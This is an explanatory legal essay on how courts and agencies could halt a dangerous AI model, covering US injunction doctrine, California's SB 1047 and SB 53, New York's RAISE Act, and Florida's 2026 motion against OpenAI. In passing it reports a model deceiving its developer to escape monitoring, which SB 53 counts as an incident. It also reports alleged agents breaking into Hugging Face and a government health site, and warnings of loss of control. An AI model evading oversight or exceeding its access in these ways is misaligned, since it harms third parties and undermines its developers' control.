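# Stopping a Dangerous AI Deployment: Court Injunctions, Administrative Blocks and Advisory Testing

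## What it means to halt an AI model by law

A government halts an AI model by law when it issues a binding order for the developer to withhold the model from users or limit what it may do for them. The term "stop order" covers any such order, whether a judge or an agency official issues it.

The question has become pressing because of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which legislators often define by the computing power used to train them. Developers and government testers examine these models for dangerous abilities before deployment, meaning release to users outside the developer. A bad test result has no legal force of its own, so someone must have the legal power to act on it. Since 2023, US state attorneys general, California's motor vehicle regulator, the Italian data protection authority and the US Commerce Department have tried to stop AI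 systems of various kinds, mostly using laws written for other purposes.

### Courts, agencies and advisers

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue an AI company on the public's behalf but cannot order it to do anything. The attorney general has to persuade a judge to grant an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies. A full trial may be a year or more away, so the most important order for a dangerous model is usually a temporary injunction, which a judge grants before trial to prevent harm while the case goes on. Federal courts call it a preliminary injunction.

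Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), governs injunctions in federal court. A judge may grant a preliminary injunction only after the AI company has had notice. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable injury will occur before the company can respond. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the company agrees to a longer term. The company can ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice.

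A judge who issues an injunction must describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail. An order to "make the model safe" would probably fail, so the plaintiff must identify the model and the function or group of users it wants cut off. The order binds only the company, its officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It does not bind someone who has already downloaded the model's files and runs them independently.

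If a statute allows it, an agency can issue an administrative block without first going to a judge. The company must obey the block first and can then seek judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the agency acted lawfully. The simplest kind of block is licence suspension, in which the agency suspends a permit the company needs to operate. In an emergency, it can do this even before a hearing. Congress has not created a licence for general-purpose AI models, so a federal official who wants to block one has to rely on a different legal power.

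Many agencies have less power than that. The Federalist Society's *Starbucks v. McKinney* lists the usual tools: regulations, in-house tribunals, fines and civil money penalties, and the right to ask a court for an injunction. An agency that can only ask a court is in much the same position as an attorney general when it needs to stop something within a week.

An advisory body has neither power. It can test a model, sometimes before release, and report its findings to the developer or the public, but the developer can release the model even if the testers object. An alarming report may still lead a developer worried about its reputation to hold the model back, and an official who does have the power to halt the model may later use the report as evidence.

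### Paying for harm and preventing it

Much of the law said to hold AI companies accountable only creates liability, a duty to pay after causing harm or breaking a rule. Damages go to the injured person, and civil penalties go to the state, which can collect them without a criminal conviction. A company that pays can continue the same conduct unless a judge also forbids it. If a statute capped the penalty at $1 million per violation and a model earned $10 million a day, one violation would cost the developer about two and a half hours of revenue. An injunction against the model would cost the developer the full $10 million each day and would protect people whom the model has not yet harmed.

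Fear of liability can lead a developer to withdraw a model before any judge has ruled. The developer will compare the profit from keeping the model on the market with the expected losses from lawsuits. Those losses are the likely award in each case multiplied by the chance of losing it, summed over everyone who might sue, plus lawyers' fees and the harm from bad publicity. If they exceed the profit, withdrawal is the sensible business decision. Because no one has ordered the withdrawal, the developer chooses its date and scope and can reverse it.

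The threat of liability deters developers least when the danger is greatest. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the damages would exceed its assets, a worse catastrophe adds nothing to its expected costs. A developer convinced that its model is safe will also see almost no chance of having to pay, whatever outside testers think. In these cases, a stop order can prevent a deployment that the threat of liability would not.

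### What a federal judge must find

A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction in federal court has to pass a four-part test, whose standard statement is in the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case in the end;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm if the judge does nothing in the meantime;
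3. the balance of hardships between the two sides tips in its favour;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

Irreparable harm means, roughly, harm that money cannot put right later. Death and serious injury qualify easily; lost income usually does not.

The case was about whales. Environmental groups sued the US Navy over sonar in training exercises off southern California, arguing that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. The lower courts restricted the sonar. They thought the groups had a strong legal case, and that with a strong case a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient: the harm has to be likely. It then decided the dispute on hardship and public interest. Senior officers had sworn that the restrictions would ruin realistic training against submarines, the justices deferred to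 that professional judgment, and the Navy won even on the assumption that the groups had proved irreparable harm. (The court of appeals, working from the Navy's own figures, had counted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals.)

That opinion is a problem for anyone trying to stop an AI model. A dangerous-capability test typically shows that a model could help someone do something terrible, but not that someone probably will before the trial is over. If a model had a one-in-twenty chance of contributing to mass deaths in the next year, that harm would not be "likely" on a literal reading of the second requirement, though hardly anyone would call the risk acceptable. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, wanted a sliding scale, on which a plaintiff with a very strong legal case could show a lower probability of harm. A scale that also took account of the size of the harm would suit AI cases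 even better, but the majority did not adopt one.

The legal claim also limits the remedy. The environmental groups claimed that the Navy had to prepare a document. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, saw no basis in that claim for stopping the training in the meantime, when a stop threatened national security. Similarly, if a state sues a developer for failing to publish a required safety report, a court might order the developer to publish the report but let the model keep running.

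Roberts did, however, think it relevant that the Navy had run these exercises for 40 years and that they were not a new activity with completely unknown effects. A new frontier model is much closer to such an activity, so a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote the passage. It may not apply widely, though, because it concerned a statute whose purpose is to produce information.

A government agency's expertise and public mandate do not entitle it to easier treatment when it seeks an injunction, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority in the Supreme Court's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024). The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organise, has its own tribunal, but cases there take years, so Congress allowed the Board to ask a federal court for an order in the meantime. After Starbucks fired several employees who were trying to unionise a store in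 Memphis, the Board asked a court to reinstate them. The court agreed under a lenient test that required only reasonable cause to believe Starbucks had broken the law, which the Board could show with a legal theory that was "substantial and not frivolous".

Thomas held that the Board must pass the same four-part test as any other party unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. He also refused to defer to the Board's view of the facts at that stage, because the judge is seeing the preliminary opinion of the agency's lawyers, not a formal agency decision. So if a federal agency took a damning test report on an AI model to court, the judge would weigh the report against evidence from the developer's experts rather than treat it as conclusive.

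Congress can make an injunction easier to get if it says so plainly. Thomas cited trademark law, under which courts presume irreparable harm once a plaintiff shows likely success. Vaguer language has not been enough. A wartime price-control statute said an injunction "shall be granted" on proof of a violation, and the Supreme Court still read it as leaving judges their discretion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the four-part test applied to the Board but thought judges should apply it with more respect for Congress's decision to put an expert agency in charge. She noted that the Memphis workers' case was still pending after more than two years. State courts follow their own rules, and some presume harm when the plaintiff is the state.

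### A hearing before the order or after it

An agency that can issue its own stop order does not have to pass the four-part test first, but it must respect due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing when government takes away liberty or property. The company nearly always gets a hearing, and the dispute is over whether it comes before or after the order. If the hearing takes 60 days and comes first, the public is exposed to the model during that time. Holding it afterward means the developer loses 60 days of revenue from the model, which is a real injustice if the agency turns out to be wrong.

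Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, gave the Supreme Court's method for choosing, which FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* describes as the currently prevailing standard. A court weighs three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much additional procedure would reduce it;
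3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the additional procedure.

George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits. A state agency reviewed his medical file, told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended, gave him a chance to reply in writing, and stopped the payments. He could have an evidentiary hearing only afterwards, and the wait from cutoff to final decision was more than a year. The Court found this constitutional because Eldridge would get his back payments if he won, and because doctors' written reports could answer the medical question fairly reliably, without anyone judging the honesty of witnesses. Powell distinguished him from people on welfare, who may have nothing to live on while they wait and for whom the Court had earlier required a hearing first. He added that the length of time someone might wrongly go without benefits also had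 to be considered.

The comparison with a benefits recipient only partly fits an AI developer. Losing income is less of a hardship for a large company than for a person living on benefits. But no one repays three months of lost sales the way the government repays benefits, and the company's customers may by then have moved to a rival. Rule 65 gives a developer some protection if the halt comes by injunction, because it requires the plaintiff to post security against a wrongful order, though it exempts the federal government. Test results somewhat resemble medical reports, in that experts write them and other experts can check them. Whether a given score means the model is dangerous in the world is more contestable, and a developer's reply is most likely to change someone's mind on that question. The government's interest in speed depends on the threat, and is strongest when the model is already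 in use and the harm could not be undone.

A 2026 dispute between the government and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, illustrates the second factor, although the government banned only procurement and Anthropic could still sell to the general public. In February and March, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual limits on how the military could use Claude. A federal district court in California blocked the measures on 26 March, and in August it held that most of the agencies involved had violated due process. Anthropic had received no notice of the factual case against it. That case rested mainly on the fear that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence, which it could have provided beforehand, that it had no access to models once they were running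 on the department's systems. The government also hadn't shown any urgency, since it planned to phase Claude out over six months.

Anthropic lost a parallel challenge to a designation under a different statute. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington applied its own four-factor test on 8 April and refused to suspend that designation while the case was pending. The court issued its final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September with one judge dissenting, and ABC News's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the government had won. A developer may therefore get relief from one court within a month but wait half a year to lose a very similar dispute in another.

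### Six questions for any stop order

Laws this different are hard to compare by the terms they use, since a "suspension" in one place may do what an "injunction" does in another. It is more useful to ask the same questions about each law.

1. Who acts? Officials see the dangers that their jobs cover, and a privacy regulator may have no power to act on a model that helps people make weapons.
2. On what finding? Some officials have to prove that the developer broke a rule, which a dangerous model need not have done. Others may act on a forecast of harm.
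3. Under what standard? The decision-maker may need only a reasonable suspicion, or may have to find the harm likely, or may have to wait for proof at trial.
4. How fast? The useful measure runs from the day someone identifies the danger to the day users lose access, and it includes the time an official spends preparing the case.
5. With what hearing? Besides the timing, it matters whether the person who hears the developer is independent of the person who wants the model stopped.
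6. How does the order end? It may expire, a court may overturn it, or the official may lift it once the developer has fixed the problem. If nobody has told the developer what would count as a fix, the last of these is not really available.

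## State laws on frontier models in California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to keep a dangerous frontier model off the market, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a much narrower law, and in 2026 New York narrowed its own frontier-model act to resemble California's. Both laws require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither appears to forbid developers from releasing a model that their own tests have shown to be dangerous.

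### The release ban in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Its central rule barred developers from offering such a model to the public, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

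The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

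California's SB 1047 left the initial risk assessment to the developer. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut down promptly every copy it controlled. No state official had to approve the release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases".

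Under SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard, a one-in-twenty chance of mass deaths could have made a release illegal, even though it would fall short of the "likely" harm that federal judges require for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge to act before trial, but California law makes this somewhat easier for the government. If a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win its case, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant unless the defendant shows otherwise.

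### What a court could have ordered

While revising *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the California Legislature kept the release ban but repeatedly changed what the attorney general could win in court. The table compares the April version, the June version that the Assembly committee analysed, and the final text.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
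| Injunction | Only for harm or an imminent risk to public safety | Only for harm or an imminent risk | No such condition in the bill |
| Order to delete the model | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Not mentioned |
| Order for a full shutdown | Yes, with no condition | Yes, but only for harm or an imminent risk | Not mentioned |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | Same | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, and only for harm or an imminent risk |
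| Specialist state body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board, with no division |

In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told clients that a court could order a developer to modify, fully shut down or delete a model. The August amendments removed those words. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, because the final text allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", and still required developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down. Deletion would have been harder to justify, because it permanently destroys a very expensive asset and a judge can usually protect the public by ordering the company to keep the model secured and out of use.

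Under the same amendments, the attorney general could still have sued before a release. The state could collect penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, but the amendments deleted that condition for injunctions. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that this brought the bill closer to ordinary California law, under which a court can forbid a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. Suing before a release might even have been a little easier than under the June version, since an injury can be irreparable without being imminent.

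The Frontier Model Division never had the power to halt a model. Under the April text, it would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published anonymised incident reports, written safety guidance and advised the attorney general on possible violations. It would also have written guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response, a route to a stop order without a lawsuit. When legislators abolished the division, they moved three of its functions to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The attorney general would have received developers' reports directly, but without a specialist office to help interpret them.

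### The argument over acting before harm

Anthropic (2024) made the most careful case against the earlier version in a letter of 23 July. It argued that AI safety was so new that best practices were still being worked out through original research. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and applying it to their first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions, which would burden developers without making anyone safer. It added that the agency might also follow a political agenda.

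Anthropic wanted the state to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish its own safety protocol, and would share liability if a defect in it contributed to a catastrophe. The letter also asked legislators to replace deletion with "full securing", in which the developer would destroy all but a few heavily guarded copies of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves.

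Supporters thought regulation should not wait for harm. The Assembly committee's analysis quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. It also quoted current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

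Anthropic's argument is much stronger against state-written safety standards than against a power to stop a release. A judge can act on a developer's own finding that a model is dangerous without knowing the best way to make models safe. Anthropic's own proposal kept enforcement before harm for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". The decision is harder when experts disagree. If the developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and the state's expert puts it at one in twenty, the judge has little basis for choosing between them because the science is immature. Supporters could fairly reply that the same uncertainty is a reason not to leave the decision to the company that profits from the release.

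After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One remaining worry was that the attorney general could enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm had occurred. Anthropic considered this much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers but still open to overreach.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, not by the risks they posed. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

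He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". In the message, he did not object to the release ban or to the attorney general's injunctions.

I would expect a dangerous small model to be a reason for widening the bill.

This makes the objection about size a weak reason to leave the largest models without a ban. The objection about basic functions is fairer, because the bill's testing and auditing duties applied to every covered model, even if its use was harmless. The release ban, however, applied only where the risk was unreasonable. Newsom also later signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which suggests that he could accept a size threshold if it carried lighter duties.

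### SB 53: publish, report and pay

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill on their report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models above the computing threshold and, with their affiliates, had annual revenue of more than $500 million.

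Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company chooses how much risk it will accept. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

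Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights, so an alarming test result does not count by itself. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

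SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model and then released it illegally could have faced a first penalty of up to $100 million if the release caused harm or an imminent risk.

SB 53 does not authorise the attorney general to seek an injunction. It does provide for injunctions to protect safety employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. An employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. Because legislators set out this remedy in such detail for employees, a court would be unlikely to infer one for the attorney general.

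SB 53 preserves remedies under other California laws. The state's unfair competition law, for example, lets the attorney general seek an injunction against an unlawful business practice, which might include a breach of SB 53. But SB 53's duties would limit what the injunction could require. A judge could order a developer to publish its risk assessment or follow its framework, but such an order would stop a release only if the framework itself prohibited it.

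Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version that would have required a company deploying a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. Committee amendments would also have required the company to disclose whether it could shut the model down. The enacted law contains neither requirement. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million in response to opponents' concerns.

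### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially close to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

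Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and New York cannot enforce the final version until they take effect on 1 January 2027.

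New York's amended RAISE Act appears to have dropped the ban on deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The penalties also fell by 90%. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists them as $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Hochul's complaint about vagueness is somewhat justified, since developers can't be sure how a court will interpret a phrase such as "unreasonable risk". Legislators could have defined the phrase more precisely, for instance by naming test results that would bar a release.

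New York created a stronger regulator than California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that developers will send their safety reports to this office instead of the attorney general. The office can also make rules. Davis Polk explains that the office will enforce some provisions against large developers while the attorney general enforces others. California's proposed Frontier Model Division would mostly have given guidance and advice.

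The new office does not appear to have the power to block the release of a model because it is dangerous. It might try to give itself that power through its rules, but a court would probably be sceptical of a rule that restored a ban the legislature had just removed. The office is more likely to help by demanding fuller reports and noticing sooner when a developer departs from its framework.

### The day before release

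Suppose a large developer tests a new model and finds that it can guide someone with no laboratory training through most steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Users can get around the safeguards in an afternoon. Safety staff call the risk unacceptable, but the chief executive decides to release the model the next morning.

Under the final version of SB 1047, the attorney general might not have known about a model's risks before its release. The developer's compliance statement, including the outcome of its risk assessment, would not have been due until 30 days after release. The published safety protocol would have described the testing procedure but not necessarily the results. The state's best chance of learning about the risks earlier would have been a report from an employee, whom the bill would have protected from retaliation.

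If the call had come in the morning, the attorney general could have asked a judge for a temporary restraining order that afternoon, though one day is very little time to prepare such a case. The main evidence would have been the developer's own test results, which its lawyers would have struggled to dismiss. They might have argued that the company had not yet broken the law because it had not released the model. The attorney general could have replied that courts grant injunctions to prevent violations as well as to end them, and that the duty to install reasonable safeguards applied before release. The order would have been simple to write, since it only had to forbid the developer from making the model available outside the company.

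SB 53 gives the attorney general much weaker grounds for stopping the release, because it doesn't forbid it. The employee could still call, and the law would protect the employee's job. But the developer could satisfy the disclosure rule by publishing its alarming results when it releases the model. If its framework promised not to deploy such a model, the release would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million after the fact. The developer might try to avoid that penalty by changing the framework the day before the release, since the law allows 30 days to publish a change and the reasons for it. The attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with the published framework, but the text doesn't clearly settle the point.

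New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have allowed much the same emergency lawsuit as SB 1047. Under the amended act, the Department of Financial Services could press a company for information and warn it about penalties, but the company could probably still deploy its model.

To stop the release, an attorney general in either state would therefore need another law that allows an injunction. One possibility is a suit for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The risk summary that SB 53 requires would be valuable evidence in such a suit, but the developer in the example would not have to publish it until it released the model.

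## Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a 1973 consumer-protection law aimed at dishonest sellers. Unlike California's SB 53, the act explicitly lets the attorney general seek an injunction. It is a fairly good fit for his requests about how OpenAI sells ChatGPT, but a poor fit for his request about new models.

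### From complaint to motion

Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in Highlands County, in central Florida. The *Complaint* from the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the trade practices act: unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Five allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The tenth alleges a public nuisance, the theory behind California's suit against OpenAI. The state asks for an injunction only on the trade practices and nuisance counts, and for damages on the other five.

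Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and given advice on murder, and that OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable while cutting short its safety testing. Rohrer (2026), in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, reports that Uthmeier also cites the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded five. Police say the alleged gunman got advice from ChatGPT on weapons, ammunition and where on campus to attack. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT answered his questions but did not encourage him.

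The trade practices act sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, Uthmeier thinks the total could reach billions of dollars. A total of $1 billion would require at least 100,000 violations. His allegation that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT makes that number more plausible.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which a defendant can do if the suit depends on federal law. It pointed to the state's use of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that the state asked on 10 July for the case to be returned to state court. The state argued that it cited COPPA only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law. According to Mealey's *Florida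 Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), the state's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay.

Florida won the dispute over which court would hear the case. On 10 September, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) that a federal judge had found no jurisdiction over the case. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law preempts, or displaces, state law.

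Uthmeier filed his motion for a temporary injunction 119 days after the complaint. Early news reports called it an emergency request, but *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) was corrected to say that he had asked for an ordinary temporary injunction. The other side normally gets notice and a hearing before a court grants one. OpenAI could argue that a state facing an urgent danger would not have waited four months. The move to federal court explains part of the delay, but Uthmeier could have filed the motion with the complaint. His better answer is that much of his evidence was new. He cited a two-day-old Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved.

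### What the order would forbid

The table sets out the main requests, as Rohrer and Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describe them.

| Florida wants the court to forbid | Development or deployment? |
|---|---|
| New models without independent safety guardrails | Development |
| Use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida | Deployment |
| Collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Deployment, though OpenAI also uses conversations to improve its models |
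| False claims that ChatGPT is safe, accurate or reliable | Deployment (marketing) |
| A human-like manner, including first-person language | Deployment (product design) |
| Prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Deployment (product design) |

The state's request about new models goes well beyond its complaint, in which it never explicitly asked the court to halt them. In June, it asked the court to end OpenAI's unlawful practices "in the State of Florida". Its closest allegation was that OpenAI designed a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. OpenAI could object that a temporary injunction should not give the state more than it could win at trial. Uthmeier could probably answer that objection by amending the complaint.

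None of Florida's requests would clearly stop OpenAI from offering a finished model to adults, even if testers had found it dangerous. California's SB 1047 took the opposite approach and would have let developers train a dangerous model but not release it.

There is a good argument for acting during development, because an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can do damage before its release. Uthmeier's newest evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He cites OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one that gained access to an Australian government health site. But if OpenAI has already trained the dangerous model, an order against developing new models comes too late.

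### What a Florida judge must find

In Florida, a plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction ordinarily has to show:

1. a substantial likelihood of winning the case;
2. a likelihood of irreparable harm without the order;
3. the lack of an adequate remedy at law, which usually means that damages paid later would not be enough;
4. that the order would serve the public interest.

The judge must make factual findings on each point. If the state wins, OpenAI can appeal immediately or ask the judge to dissolve the order. Florida's rules require a hearing within five days of a request to dissolve it.

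The test is easier for a state that is enforcing a statute. Florida's appeals courts have generally presumed irreparable harm in such cases and have not required the state to show that damages would be inadequate. The trade practices act also lets the attorney general sue someone who has not yet broken it but is likely to, and lets the judge put reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future business. (Uthmeier's office still alleged irreparable injury in the complaint, presumably to be safe.)

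This presumption could remove the greatest obstacle a plaintiff would face in federal court. Uthmeier quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who said in September that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A meaningful risk may be much less than an even chance, so it might not satisfy the Supreme Court's requirement in *Winter* that the harm be likely. In Florida, the state might not need to prove any particular probability of harm, but it would still have to show that the conduct it wants to stop probably violates the trade practices act.

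The request about children's data has the clearest legal basis. Breaking another law against unfair practices, such as COPPA, also violates the trade practices act. The state says OpenAI starts collecting personal data before a user has created an account. But to show a breach of COPPA, the state must prove either that OpenAI directs ChatGPT at children or that the company actually knows it is collecting a child's data. The complaint alleges actual knowledge only "on information and belief", which means the state's lawyers think it is true but don't know it first-hand.

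The request about advertising is also fairly strong. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is specific enough for a judge to compare with the evidence. OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission is much vaguer.

To get the ban on minors, the state has to show that ChatGPT causes substantial injury, that users could not reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Many teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a judge might prefer stricter age checks and parental controls to a complete ban.

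The request about new models is the weakest. The trade practices act covers only "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. OpenAI does none of these when it trains a model that nobody outside the company can use. Uthmeier could reply that OpenAI trains models to sell them, and that the legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally. But the judge would still have to find that OpenAI will probably market the next model unfairly or deceptively, before knowing what that model can do or what safeguards it will have.

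The injuries are also a problem for Florida's request. The reported victims of OpenAI's agents include Hugging Face, the coding service RubyGems and an Australian health department, and none of them is a Florida consumer. The shooting and the suicides are more closely connected to Florida, but the trade practices act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. The state can answer that it wants to end a practice, not collect compensation for the victims. A judge might well accept that, though OpenAI would have a reasonable argument against it.

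Finally, the state needs evidence that a judge can use. News reports are generally hearsay, so the Axios report would not by itself prove that the incidents happened. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's own statements are easier to use, because a plaintiff can quote a defendant's words against it. Christiano's statements might count as OpenAI's, since the foundation is a defendant, but only if he made them as part of his work for the foundation. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher whom the state also quotes, would probably have to testify or give a sworn statement.

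### OpenAI's public support for a slowdown

In the motion, the state argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed the injunction and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". (In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.) Uthmeier said in a video that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

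A company consents to an injunction by agreeing to its terms in court, usually after its lawyers have negotiated the wording, so calling for a slowdown is not legal consent to this order. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios on the day of the motion that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

A developer may want all developers to slow down but expect to lose customers if it slows down alone. It can then sincerely call for a general rule and still oppose an order that binds only itself. An order against OpenAI might also do little for safety if its rivals kept building equally dangerous models.

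OpenAI's statements are still useful to Uthmeier as evidence. After its chief executive had argued for slowing down, the company would find it awkward to tell a judge that slower development would harm the public. The state also says OpenAI has conceded that its product poses an "existential risk to the continued survival of humankind". Such a concession would help show that the danger is real, but not that training the next model breaks Florida law. Judges should be reluctant to treat warnings as consent, because executives would soon stop giving warnings if they did.

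Shortly before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models. It said it would resume only with additional safeguards and "alignment improvements", meaning better ways to make models behave as intended. While the pause lasts, a court order would be less of a burden on OpenAI. The company can also argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. Judges are usually sceptical of this argument, because a company that stops voluntarily can start again.

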